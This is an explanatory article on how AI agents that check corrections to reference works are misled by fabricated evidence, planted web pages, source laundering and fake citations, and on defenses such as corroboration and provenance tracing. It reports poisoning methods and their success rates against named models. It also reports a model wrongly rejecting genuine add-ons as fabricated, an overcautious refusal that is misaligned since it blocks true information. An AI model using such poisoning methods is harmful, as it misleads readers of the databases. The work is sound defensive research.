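In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models false claims with fabricated evidence and no way to search. One model drafted the evidence, then criticized and rewrote it over several rounds to remove conflicts with well-known facts. The tested models rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. For the subtlest claims, the first draft slightly lowered GPT-5's average rating, from 1.94 with no evidence to 1.72, but after three rounds of rewriting the rating was 3.91. Across all models, ratings rose by an average of 93 percent, nearly doubling.

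People who only read the evidence would probably have trouble too, since human experts judged 89.5 percent of it credible. Wan and colleagues propose having another model describe the purpose of the evidence before the main model reads it. This lowered belief by 8 to 41 percent, depending on the models. The method would be awkward to use on submissions, because honest people also choose evidence to support their case, so the warning would apply to everyone and be of little use.

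Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, studied agents that search the web over many steps and then write a report. With two open-source agents, each running on three models, a single false document led to a false conclusion in an average of 54.7 percent of reports, compared with none without it. Adding more false documents made little difference.

Their test of Google's Gemini Deep Research comes closest to a submission. The researchers could not alter the system's search results, so they supplied the false documents directly and left web search on. The system adopted the false conclusion in 27 percent of reports when given one document and 54 percent when given three. These documents resembled scientific papers from prestigious institutions. When the institutions were obscure, the rate with three documents was only 8 percent.

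When the false document arrived mattered more than its place in the search results. In the open-source agents, false documents succeeded 40.5 percent of the time when supplied before the research began and 85.5 percent of the time when supplied just before the agent wrote its report. Later searches have time to contradict evidence that arrives early. Gatekeepers usually receive the submission first, which should help, but an agent that rereads the submission just before its verdict may lose that benefit.

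A gatekeeper also has a narrower job than a report writer, since it must decide on one proposed change, and there is some reason to think this helps. Zhu and colleagues used only documents that five models with web search had all identified as misleading when checking them one at a time. The agents then accepted many of the same documents during a longer task. But the experiment can't show how often a focused check would fail, because the researchers rewrote or dropped any document that even one of the five models considered genuine.

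### Planted pages and current search agents

Operators can reduce the submitter's advantage by refusing to publish anything the agent can't confirm elsewhere. A dishonest submitter would then have to plant pages for the agent to find. Planted pages can mislead chatbots outside the laboratory. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a *South China Morning Post* report on a televised consumer investigation from March 2026. The investigators put invented reviews, rankings and testimonials online for a nonexistent fitness tracker called Apollo-9. Several chatbots then named it among their top recommendations.

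In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) replaced up to three of the top search results with planted pages. They asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and counted how often each model recommended the attacker's chosen product or service. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, while Gemini 3 Flash did in 31.4 percent of cases. Hidden instructions almost never worked. On average, a single page imitating an institution succeeded in 14 percent of cases, three pages that seemed to agree independently succeeded in 25 percent, and a chain of pages citing one another succeeded in 37 percent.

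Gemini 3 Flash accepted the claim 39 percent of the time with one planted page and 77 percent with three different pages that seemed to agree independently. Repeating the same page had almost no effect. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a similar pattern in other work. Modern agents follow up and cross-check, so other results often weaken the effect of a single false page, but an attacker who can get coordinated pages into every search does much better. A submitter who suggests the search terms can do this more easily.

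Bi and colleagues tested ten newer agents, again with invented brands. The agents could run searches and open pages for up to ten rounds. When they encountered a planted page, they endorsed the false brand between 27 and 69 percent of the time, depending on the model and how elaborate the pages were. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 30 percent of the time when the pages made bare assertions and 52 percent when they included ratings, certificates and test reports.

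It's hard to tell from these results whether newer models are safer. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it did much worse on Bi and colleagues' test than Sonnet did on Chen and colleagues' test. The scoring explains some of this gap, because Bi and colleagues counted even a remark that a product was "worth considering," and a gatekeeper should need more than that to change a record. But models differed enough within each test that an operator should test the model it plans to use rather than assume a recent one is safe.

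Letting a model reason before answering also had mixed effects. It reduced endorsements of false brands by 10 to 16 percentage points in the two models Bi and colleagues compared under their standard prompt. Wan and colleagues found that reasoning made Qwen-turbo believe false claims more. Qwen-turbo couldn't search, so it could reason only from the fabricated evidence and its own memory, which may explain the difference.

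The agents rarely checked anything, which is the most useful finding for gatekeepers. Bi and colleagues counted a check when an agent searched for confirmation of the specific claim and then opened a new page that the attacker had not planted. Agents did this in about 2 percent of the cases where they saw false pages. A prompt urging caution raised the figure to 17 percent and helped some models considerably, but GPT-5.6-sol hardly improved. *SafeSearch* (2025), which tested search agents on 300 cases of unreliable results, likewise found that reminders gave limited protection.

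Agents that checked a false claim after first accepting it usually dropped it. With the cautious prompt, they did so in 17 of 23 cases. The sample is small, and agents that check may differ in other ways from those that don't. Still, the main weakness seems to be that the agents seldom look for independent evidence, and software can require them to.

### How corroboration would work

Corroboration means confirming a claim with evidence that its submitter did not provide. The operator can enforce this by having the system block the agent from publishing a change until it has recorded an independent source. This is probably more dependable than prompting the model to be skeptical.

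The submitter's evidence should stay separate from the agent's own search. For example, one agent can search with only the proposed change, in a standard form, without the submitter's links, documents or explanation. Another agent can then compare its findings with the submission. Experiments by Zhu and colleagues suggest why the separation matters. A second agent checked each finished report claim by claim, but it searched the same contaminated collection. With DeerFlow, one of the open-source agents tested, the share of reports with false conclusions fell from 60–76 percent to 20–58 percent. For one model, combining this check with a cautious prompt worked slightly worse than either defense alone, possibly because the checker had found the same false documents again.

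Separating the searches prevents the submitter from directly choosing the sources and search terms. The agent can still find pages that the submitter planted beforehand, but an attacker needs more of them and better luck.

The agent should also open the cited page and check that it supports the exact change. This takes little effort and would catch errors like the mismatched dates in Grokipedia's article on Feist. It won't catch a well-made fabricated source, which will support exactly what the submitter claims. A person who reviews the decision later can also be misled, because the page they see may differ from the one the agent checked. *Security of Deep Research Agents* explains that a website can detect an agent and show it false content while showing human visitors a clean page. The agent should therefore save a copy of what it read.

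Confirming sources have to be independent of one another, and several sites repeating one report count as a single source. Counting how many sources agree can even help an attacker. When Wu and colleagues had the model judge each passage separately and take a majority vote, their attack often became more successful, especially on scientific claims. The agent needs to know where each source got its information, which is much harder than counting sources.

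If the search finds no evidence for or against the change, the agent should leave it unpublished and wait. Waiting is especially sensible for news. In Schlichtkrull's tests, models relayed nearly all the false documents about charities, and he notes that people often want to donate immediately after a disaster, before good evidence has appeared online. Reliable reports may appear within a few days, but an attacker's pages may also spread in that time, so the agent should not treat every new page as confirmation.

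If the existing record is wrong, readers keep seeing the error while the agent waits. When the agent can't confirm the existing text either, as with the invented articles in Savage's entry, it may do better to remove the disputed statement if the database allows an empty field.

### Facts with few sources

Corroboration works best for facts that many people have written about. An agent checking a false date for a famous battle will find hundreds of pages that contradict it, but if the agent checks a false birthplace for a minor poet, one planted page could be the only result.

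Under the earlier formula for the share of published changes that are wrong, if half of submissions are wrong and the agent misjudges a tenth of both the true and the false ones, one published change in ten is wrong. Those rates might fit a well-documented subject. For an obscure subject, an agent that publishes only what it can confirm might still be fooled by 10 percent of the false changes but confirm only 20 percent of the true ones. A third of what it publishes would then be wrong, and it would hold back four out of five good corrections. These figures are invented and probably too favorable to the agent, since planted pages should work better when there are fewer genuine pages to contradict them.

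None of these studies tested obscure facts directly. The nearest evidence comes from a smaller experiment by Chen and colleagues, who invented add-ons for AI assistants such as the open-source program OpenClaw and planted three pages recommending each one. Fewer than 1 percent of the attacks in their main test had succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini, but it recommended the invented add-on in 17 of 18 cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 16 of 18.

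The GPT models ran few searches, so Chen and colleagues think they resisted the earlier attacks largely by relying on prior knowledge. That is a good defense when the subject is well known, but it can't help with an add-on that nobody has heard of, or, presumably, with many small corrections to a reference work.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended none of the invented add-ons, but it was also too suspicious of real ones. In ten tests on OpenClaw without planted pages, it never gave a useful answer, and in eight it wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fabricated or unsafe. A gatekeeper like this would refuse true changes about unfamiliar subjects along with false ones, so even the people who know most about a neglected subject would struggle to correct the data on it.

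For some obscure facts, one authoritative source is enough. The publisher's page can confirm whether a paper is free to read, and a court's register can confirm the date of a judgment. The agent should find that source through an address the operator already trusts, not through the submitter's link. Other facts have no such register. A café's website may be the only source for its opening hours, and a scammer can make a convincing copy of it. Calling the phone number already on record would be a better check than running another search.

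## How does a false claim acquire respectable citations?

Corroboration fails when all the sources an agent finds took the claim from the same place. This can happen without anyone planting a page. Citogenesis is the loop in which someone adds an unsourced claim to a reference work, a writer repeats it elsewhere, and an editor then cites that writer as the source. Randall Munroe coined the word in his 2011 xkcd web comic *Citogenesis*. In the comic, a man types into Wikipedia that the physicist Steven Chu, later the US energy secretary, designed the "scroll lock" key in college. A hurried journalist copies this into a news story, and an editor cites the story on Wikipedia. More careful writers then look for a source, find the story, and repeat the claim.

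### The inventor of the toaster

One student joke went around this loop for ten years. According to the BBC's *Alan MacMasters*, a university lecturer warned his class against using Wikipedia on February 6, 2012, and mentioned that a friend had named himself there as the toaster's inventor. A student called Alex replaced the friend's name with Alan MacMasters, the name of the classmate sitting beside him. The BBC gives no dates for most of the books and articles that repeated the claim, so the last column of this table is partly a reconstruction.

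| Date | What happened | What a checker could have found |
|---|---|---|
| February 6, 2012 | Alex edits the toaster article to say that MacMasters invented it in Edinburgh in 1893 | Only Wikipedia, with a different inventor in the previous version |
| Soon afterward | The *Daily Mirror* lists MacMasters's toaster among life-changing British inventions | A national newspaper, with nothing older behind it |
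| February 2013 | Alex creates a biography of MacMasters, with an edited photograph of himself | Two Wikipedia articles and the newspaper |
| The following years | Alex adds more stories, other media repeat them, and he cites the results | A biography full of references, more than a dozen books and a Scottish government website |
| 2018 | The Bank of England includes MacMasters among 989 eligible names for a new £50 note | An official list that seems to confirm he existed |
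| July 2022 | Adam, a 15-year-old in Kent, writes on Reddit that the photograph looks fake | The same sources, and the first public doubt |

The evidence seemed to improve every year, although nobody had learned anything new about the toaster's history. Alex recalled that the media would pick up his claims, he would cite the coverage, and "they would become fact." A checker who counted sources would therefore have been more confident in 2022 than in 2012. But on every date in the table, a search for anything published before February 6, 2012, should have found nothing, which is very odd for something supposedly invented in 1893. Toaster collectors and museum curators told the BBC that the first patent for a commercially successful toaster dates from 1909.

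A checker needs to compare a source's publication date with the date the claim entered the reference work, which may be years before anyone disputes it. In one example from Wikipedia's list of citogenesis incidents, someone added an unsourced statement in June 2006 that the Chinese use the goumi shrub for both food and medicine. In January 2008, a publisher called MobileReference released an encyclopedia of trees and shrubs compiled from Wikipedia articles, including the one with this statement. An editor removed the statement from a related Wikipedia article in May 2013 because it still had no source, and someone immediately restored it, citing the MobileReference book. Although the book came out five years before this dispute, the claim had already been on Wikipedia for a year and a half by then. The statement may well be true, but the book couldn't count as evidence for it.

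Citogenesis can also lead editors to reject true corrections. In February 2009, an anonymous editor of the German Wikipedia, a journalist, wrote as a joke that people called Karl-Marx-Allee, a boulevard in Berlin, "Stalin's bathroom." Several publications repeated the nickname. When the journalist later tried to remove it, other editors put it back because it now had reliable citations. The journalist eventually had to confess in an article. The other editors were following a sensible rule, and a gatekeeper agent with the same rule would probably have restored the nickname too.

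These are only the cases somebody caught. Input's *A long-running Wikipedia hoax and the problem of circular reporting* points out that citogenesis is so hard to detect that nobody can really know how common it is.

### Five articles, one piece of evidence

In the diagram below, each branch leads from a source to a publication that copied it.

```
unsourced edit in a reference work
├── newspaper A
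│   └── book D
├── newspaper B
└── website C
    └── book E
```

If an editor now cites book D in the reference work, the loop is complete. An agent that searches for the claim finds five publications of different kinds, but they contain no information beyond the original edit.

Suppose a claim has a 10 percent chance of being true before anyone looks for evidence, so the odds are 1 to 9. Suppose also that an independent report is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One such report multiplies the odds by 4, making them 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31 percent. Five independent reports multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, which raises the probability to about 99 percent.

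If all five publications copied the edit without checking it, then once the edit existed, they were equally likely to appear whether it was true or false, so each multiplies the odds by 1. Even if the edit itself deserves the full factor of 4, which is generous for an anonymous change with no source, the claim has only a 31 percent chance of being true. An agent that counts the publications as five separate sources would be almost certain of it.

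A copy of a claim can still add evidence. Book D does if its author checked the claim against a patent register, because the author would have dropped some false claims after checking. But if a book cites only newspaper A, an agent has no reason to assume that anyone made such a check.

### The Pravda network

Journalists spread the toaster story without working for Alex, but source laundering can also be a deliberate campaign, in which someone passes a claim through intermediate publications to hide its weak or false origin. The Moscow-based Pravda network does this on a large scale. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, its roughly 150 websites published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 65 per site per day. The sites look independent of one another but mostly republish material from Russian state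 media, pro-Kremlin influencers and government agencies.

In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), the Atlantic Council's DFRLab and the Finland-based group CheckFirst report that Wikipedia articles and X's Community Notes often cite the Pravda network's domains, and that popular chatbots also draw on them. A reader of such a Wikipedia article sees a footnote to a news site and has to trace it further to find the Russian state outlet behind it.

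How the links got into Wikipedia is less clear. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* concludes that the network is trying to pollute Wikipedia and language models, and is succeeding. Riddle, a publication on Russian affairs, reports that the French agency Viginum documented people systematically inserting the links. But an ordinary editor could also have found one of the pages in a search and cited it in good faith, and a link alone doesn't show which happened.

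Researchers disagree most about the effect on chatbots. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, calls the network's tactic "LLM grooming," which means flooding the web with a claim so that language models absorb it in training or find it in searches. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's narratives about a third of the time. But NewsGuard asked specifically about the network's claims, so the figure doesn't show how often people encounter them in ordinary use.

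Other researchers attribute the problem mainly to gaps in coverage. Underreported subjects may have few trustworthy pages, so a chatbot searching for an answer finds the network's pages. They want better coverage of neglected subjects and think that talk of manipulation overstates the threat, though they describe their audit as preliminary and narrow.

The disagreement affects the choice of defense. If the claims come from searches, the operator of a gatekeeper can block the network's sites. The agent will then often find nothing, in which case it should wait. Blocking won't help if the model absorbed the claims in training. An operator could get some idea of where the claims come from by asking the model the same questions with web search turned off. In either case, a submitter who wants to slant an entry on an obscure subject has a large supply of ready-made citations.

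### Fake scholars and purchased citations

Academic citations allow more exact measurements because researchers can plant some and see how many an index counts. They usually target Google Scholar, a free search engine for academic work that shows how often other papers cite each author. In *The Google Scholar Experiment*, Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2013) put false papers online and saw real researchers' citation counts jump.

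In *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) invented a scholar at an invented university and had ChatGPT write 20 papers on fake news that cited only one another. Authorea, OSF and ResearchGate, which host papers without peer review, accepted them. arXiv wouldn't give the scholar an account, because it requires an email address from a credible institution or an endorsement by another user.

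Google Scholar credited the invented scholar with 380 citations and listed the profile as the 36th most cited in fake news. For comparison, 20 papers that each cite the other 19 produce 380 citations (20 × 19), and doubling the number of papers roughly quadruples the total. Google Scholar also counted citations to papers that the researchers had listed but never written. Authorea deleted the account and its papers after two weeks, but the citations stayed, so anyone checking later would have seen the count but not the evidence of how it arose.

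The researchers also bought 50 citations to the invented scholar from a company that advertised a "booster" service. The citations came from five papers, four of them in the same special issue of a chemistry journal. In two of the papers, the main text mentioned none of the works in the reference list. In the other three, it omitted 69 to 90 percent of them. Anyone who read the papers would have noticed the omissions, but an index that counts citations from reference lists would still include them.

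People have good reason to pay for citations. Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed faculty at ten leading universities and found that most respondents consider citations when they evaluate candidates, and that over 60 percent of those who do get the numbers from Google Scholar. Only 574 of more than 30,000 people replied, so the percentages may not represent all faculty.

The researchers propose detecting bulk citations with the *c*²-index, the largest number *n* such that *n* papers each cite a scholar at least *n* times. Among 900 randomly chosen profiles, the highest value was 25, while five suspicious profiles scored between 23 and 45. Some honest scientists also score high because colleagues often cite many of their papers together. The share of a scholar's citations that arrive in bulk helps separate the two groups, since it never exceeded 20 percent for the Nobel laureates and other highly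 cited scientists in the comparison. A gatekeeper could similarly give less weight to ten pages from one publisher than to ten from different publishers.

### References that are not in the paper

A publisher can also create citations without changing any paper. When publishers register a paper with Crossref, most also send its reference list. Crossref passes the list on uncorrected, and citation indexes collect it. *Sneaked references* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2023) describes an article that raised suspicion because it had 107 citations but only 62 downloads in under two months. Most of the papers that supposedly cited it did not mention it. Someone had added the references only to the registered metadata.

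In three journals from one publisher, at least 5,978 of 65,836 registered references (9 percent) were sneaked references of this kind, and they mainly benefited two researchers. One paper listed seven references, but its Crossref record contained those seven and 40 more. Dimensions, a commercial index, showed 13 sneaked references for the same paper and none of the seven real ones.

The same team later found a larger case, described in *Detection of metadata manipulations* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2025). They counted 80,205 sneaked references in 2,782 records from a single journal, all citing that journal. Of these, 6,059 cited one article. OpenAlex showed about 1,800 citations for it and Dimensions about 1,700, so many of the false citations had reached both indexes. The researchers saw no reason to blame the article's authors, and could not tell whether the publisher had manipulated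 the records or had faulty software. Another journal, on laser dentistry, had padded every reference list it registered to 155 entries, most likely by mistake.

An agent that handles corrections to bibliographic records can mistake copies for independent evidence. If a submitter asks OpenAlex to add a missing citation, the agent may find the citation in both Crossref and Dimensions and conclude that two databases independently confirm it. But both may have copied the same publisher's list, so the agent has to open the paper and look for the reference there.

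That check is practical for a single request but not yet for a whole index. When Besançon and colleagues compared the lengths of registered and printed reference lists for 47 million documents, software flagged more than 4 million. Many were probably false alarms, partly because the software missed references in supplementary files.

### Invented references in 2025 and 2026

Language models are a new source of false references, mostly, it seems, because authors are careless. When authors ask a model for references, it may produce plausible titles of papers that don't exist, and some authors paste them in without checking.

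Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They looked up each title in large databases and measured how far the share of unmatched titles had risen above its level before language models became common, so that ordinary typing errors and obscure works would not count. They estimate that the four collections studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued. By August, invented references made up 1.91 percent of references on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law, 0.39 percent on arXiv and 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles.

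Moderators and reviewers catch few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of those submitted to arXiv pass its moderators. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3 percent of the invented references remained in the published versions.

A separate audit in *The Lancet*, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, found a similar rise. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that about one biomedical paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The University of Eastern Finland, whose researchers took part in the audit, reports that 4,046 of 97.1 million references were fabricated and that publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected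 articles.

That total is about 0.004 percent of the references, far below the 0.27 percent that Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central. Part of the gap is due to timing, since the *Lancet* figure averages over three years and the other describes the end of a steep rise. The methods differ more. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, explain that the *Lancet* team verified only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, the standard identifiers for papers, so an invented reference with neither would not have counted. Practical Neurology notes that the audit also didn't estimate how many fabrications it missed. The *Lancet* figure is therefore best read as a minimum, while the estimate by Zhao and colleagues depends on the assumption that language models caused the rise in unmatched titles.

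Invented references are also increasing at computing conferences. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of the papers came from the most recent meeting. At the SIGCSE technical symposium on computing education, invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, according to *Testing Our Foundations* (2026).

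Studies disagree about how fabricated references are spread among papers. Zhao and colleagues found many papers with a few invented references each and rejected the idea that a small group of bad papers is responsible. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reports the opposite for 50 surveys of AI research, where four papers contained all 13 fabricated references and one of those four had seven. Fifty papers are too few to overturn a study of 2.5 million, but an agent that finds one invented reference in a submitted document should check the others, because one article in the *Lancet* audit had 18 fake references out of 30.

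### How an invented reference becomes a record

An invented paper can acquire an index entry of its own. When Google Scholar's software finds a reference that it can't match to any document, it may create a record from the reference alone, with "citation" in front of the title. This is useful for real books and articles that are not online. But Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes a nonexistent paper that had collected 43 citations this way. Some of the citing papers carried dates of 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so the original mistake may have been human. (Tay, a librarian, cautions that the citing papers came from poor sources and that their dates may be wrong too.)

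Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper. It replied that the paper existed and pointed to a web page that cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake, but its answers changed with the wording of the question. An agent with web search can therefore take a mention of a document as proof that the document exists.

Even researchers who study invented references depend partly on citation records. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so an invented reference cited by enough papers would have passed. They also found a growing number of Google Scholar records that matched no real publication.

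OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, another academic index, appear not to create records from unmatched references, which Tay considers an important safeguard. Loose matching software can still attach an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title, and the index then counts it as a citation of that paper.

A gatekeeper can't solve this by rejecting every reference it fails to find. Badalova and Mayr tested five automatic checkers on 104 references, of which 71 were real and 33 were invented or had serious errors. The most sensitive checker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the real ones. Another missed 15 of the bad references and flagged 20 of the real ones. An agent that treated such a flag as proof would refuse many honest submissions, especially those citing older or less widely indexed work.

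### Why the counts are easy to manufacture

Fake scholars, sneaked references and the toaster hoax all exploit the same shortcut. The people who run an index or an encyclopedia want to know whether experts value a paper or whether a claim is true. Because that is hard to establish, they settle for something that software or a busy editor can read quickly, such as an entry in a reference list or a mention in a newspaper. Once these signals bring rewards, people produce them directly. Companies sell entries in reference lists, and Alex collected newspaper mentions of a man he had made up.

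An index could ignore references that never appear in a paper's main text. This would have removed most of the purchased citations that Ibrahim and colleagues examined, but it might not work for long, because sellers could have a language model write a sentence about each one. They would find it much harder to produce a document that existed before the claim did, so document dates are a better basis for a defense than citation counts.

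### Tracing a claim to its origin

Provenance tracing means working backward from a source to the place where its author got the claim. To find the claim's earliest appearance, an agent can search for its most distinctive part and sort the results by date. Wikipedia editors did this for "Jewel Voice Broadcast," a supposed English name for the radio address in which Emperor Hirohito announced Japan's surrender. Google Books appeared to contain no use of the phrase from before 2006, when a user added it to Wikipedia as a literal translation from Japanese. Although editors knew this origin, they voted in 2020 to keep the phrase as the article's title because so many recent sources used it.

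The agent then compares the dates of its sources with the reference work's history. A source published before the claim entered the reference work can't have copied it from there. A later source may have, so it should count only if its author names an older document or had direct knowledge. A gatekeeper should check the history of other reference works as well as its own. In 2019, the physician James Heilman discovered that DrugBank, an online database about medicines, had copied a lot of text from Wikipedia articles, many of which cited DrugBank. An agent working for either one could have taken the other as confirmation.

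Next, the agent groups the copies. Shared wording is the most obvious clue, but shared mistakes are often better, because two people rarely make the same mistake independently. In 2016, an anonymous user added three unsourced statements to the Wikipedia article on Chamaki, a village in Iran, including that its church was called "Saint Merry." In 2020, a *Tehran Times* article repeated all three. Given the odd spelling, the newspaper probably didn't have its own source. Shared ownership matters too, so the 150 Pravda sites should count as one publisher.

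Finally, the agent counts the separate origins and judges each one. For the toaster claim in 2022, more than a dozen books, a government website and a bank's list would have counted as one origin, a student's unsourced edit. The agent should then refuse to add the claim, or remove it if the entry already contains it.

Tracing a claim to its origin takes more searches than looking for sources that agree with it, and many corrections, such as a change to a paper's open-access status, don't need it. It is worth the extra searches when every available source is secondhand, particularly if the claim is old and all the sources are recent.

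### What tracing cannot see

A web search covers only some published sources. Since 2008, Wikipedia had stated that the former Canadian prime minister Arthur Meighen attended Osgoode Hall Law School. A newspaper repeated this in 2012, and someone cited the newspaper in 2021. Several biographies, including a detailed one in three volumes, make clear that Meighen never went to law school. An agent without access to those books could have noticed that the newspaper article appeared after the Wikipedia claim, but it could not have learned that the claim was false.

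The same limit can hurt true claims. If an editor takes a fact from an old printed book and forgets to cite it, Wikipedia may be the first place the fact appears online, and every later web page will look like a copy. Earlier sources may also be in another language, and Farsi sources may exist for the other statements about Chamaki. A late first appearance is therefore a good reason to ask the submitter for an older source, but it doesn't prove that somebody made the claim up.

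Many web pages also have no date, and the dates on others can be wrong. Publishers change articles without saying so, and someone who buys an expired domain can put a backdated page at an old address. A copy in a web archive proves that a page existed by a certain day, but the lack of one proves very little. Pages also disappear. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 32 percent of the papers that cited the five suspicious authors were no longer on the sites that had hosted them.

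An early date doesn't make a claim true. Many articles state that Bill Gates's house is nicknamed "Xanadu 2.0," and some of them may have copied Wikipedia. The name didn't originate there, because it was already the title of an article about the house in 1997, before Wikipedia existed. But none of the articles quotes Gates or anyone else in a position to know. Dates help even less with breaking news, because true and false reports appear within the same few hours.

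Occasionally a false claim becomes true. In 2006, a prankster wrote on Wikipedia that the man on the Pringles can was called Julius Pringles. Kellogg's later bought the brand and used the name in its official marketing. An agent would now be wrong to reject the name because it started as a prank, although rejecting it in 2006 would have been right.

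## Can an agent trust a source because of its domain?

An agent may need many searches to trace a claim to its origin, but it can read a web address immediately. A domain reputation heuristic is a rule for judging a document by the standing of the website or publisher it appears under. An agent using this rule gives a page at bbc.co.uk more weight than the same text on an unknown blog.

Judging a source by its domain takes almost no effort and is often right, because established publishers usually employ editors, issue corrections and suffer when they make serious mistakes. The agent also has few alternatives, since it can't visit a factory or interview a minister and has to decide whether to believe the people who did. Librarians and journalists rely on reputation for the same reason.

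An agent that relies on the address alone is treating it as the answer to three separate questions:

- Who controls the site now?
- Did this page go through the site's editorial process?
- Does the page support the proposed change?

A domain is fair evidence of who controls the site and weaker evidence that an editor saw the page, but it is no evidence that the page supports the change. Grokipedia, for example, cited a 2017 article for a death in 2021, which the article could not have confirmed, whoever published it.

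### Changing only the name

Researchers can measure how much a source's name affects a model's judgment by changing the name and keeping the text the same. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, showed 12 models pairs of news stories with the same meaning, labeled with different outlets, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favored the same outlets, and larger models usually had stronger preferences.

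The researchers then used real coverage of 3,855 events, with three articles per event: one from a left-leaning outlet, one from a centrist outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. When they swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices shifted noticeably. Most models favored left-leaning and centrist names, even on articles from right-leaning outlets.

Some of these preferences are sensible. When choosing between research papers, models picked the one labeled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time for health topics, but only 19 percent of the time for computer vision. A well-informed person would probably do something similar.

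A more worrying problem is that some models give a source's name more weight than its evidence. *Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) tested seven models that can read images on screenshots of news articles. Each article had two versions with the same facts, one citing named people and public records and the other using anonymous sources and sensational language. In five models, the outlet's name affected the credibility rating more than the quality of the sourcing did. In four, the web domain alone had a larger effect than the sourcing.

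In the model studied most closely, a badly sourced article under a prestigious name scored the equivalent of an 83 percent chance of "yes, credible," while a well-sourced article under a tabloid's name scored 27 percent. The model was asked whether this was a credible news source, so giving the name some weight was reasonable. But the same model could tell good sourcing from bad when asked about it directly, so it had detected the evidence and given it less weight than the name.

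Labels other than publishers' names can also affect how a model judges a text. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, collected 192,000 assessments of short texts on social, political and health topics from four models. The models' assessments agreed closely when no author was given, but this agreement broke down when the researchers attributed a text to another language model or to a person of a particular nationality.

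*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models on pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or event. The sources were also invented, so the models could not know their track records. Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. But when the researchers showed a social media user's table twice, every model preferred it to the government's, although the second copy added no evidence.

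This weakness may not affect every current agent. Chen and colleagues found that repeating a planted page had almost no effect on Gemini 3 Flash, and Schuster and colleagues did not let their models reason before answering. Removing exact copies before the model reads the evidence is still an easy precaution, though reworded copies are harder to catch.

Telling models to ignore the source had mixed results. In the news experiment by Khan and colleagues, an instruction not to favor any source did little to reduce the models' preference and sometimes strengthened it. Liao and Cao told their main model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet, which reduced the effect of the outlet's name by 89 percent. Their articles contained obvious signs of good or bad sourcing that the model could use instead, whereas the models in the Khan experiment had to choose among three ordinary news reports.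 An operator can instead use software to remove the outlet's name before the model reads the page.

Most of the models in these experiments were small or are now old. But both teams that compared sizes found stronger preferences in larger models, so newer models may well rely on names too.

### Giving the model a rating

An operator could ask a model to rate each outlet, but models have trouble with less familiar ones. Yang and Menczer (2024) audited eight models in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models* and found that larger models declined to rate outlets more often than smaller ones because they lacked information.

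Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, gave three models the homepage text of 2,302 news sites and compared their verdicts with NewsGuard's human ratings. The models recognized 85 to 97 percent of the unreliable sites, but GPT-4o mini also called 33 percent of the reliable ones unreliable. All three models made this mistake more often with right-leaning sites. The models had less information than the human raters, because NewsGuard also considers correction policies and other factors that a homepage may not reveal.

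Another option is to give the model existing human ratings. Ge, Wu and colleagues, in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), tested this with CONFACT, a collection of claims on which web pages disagree. They started with 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had judged true or false, and retrieved the top ten Google results for each. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 claims, and human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of them. For example, Iran's Mehr News Agency reported that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron, while the BBC reported that Pogba called the story fake.

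Three open-weight models then judged the claims. About 80 percent of the claims in the larger set were false, so a model could be right about 80 percent of the time by rejecting every claim. Taking a majority vote among the retrieved passages produced almost exactly this result. The researchers therefore also used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on true and false claims. Majority voting scored only 46 out of 100 on this measure.

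When the models read the passages together, Llama scored 66 and Mistral 71. Adding a description of each outlet's record raised these scores to 69 and 73. The descriptions came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, or from a model if the website hadn't rated the outlet. The article's text reports a ten-point improvement for Llama, but its results table shows about three.

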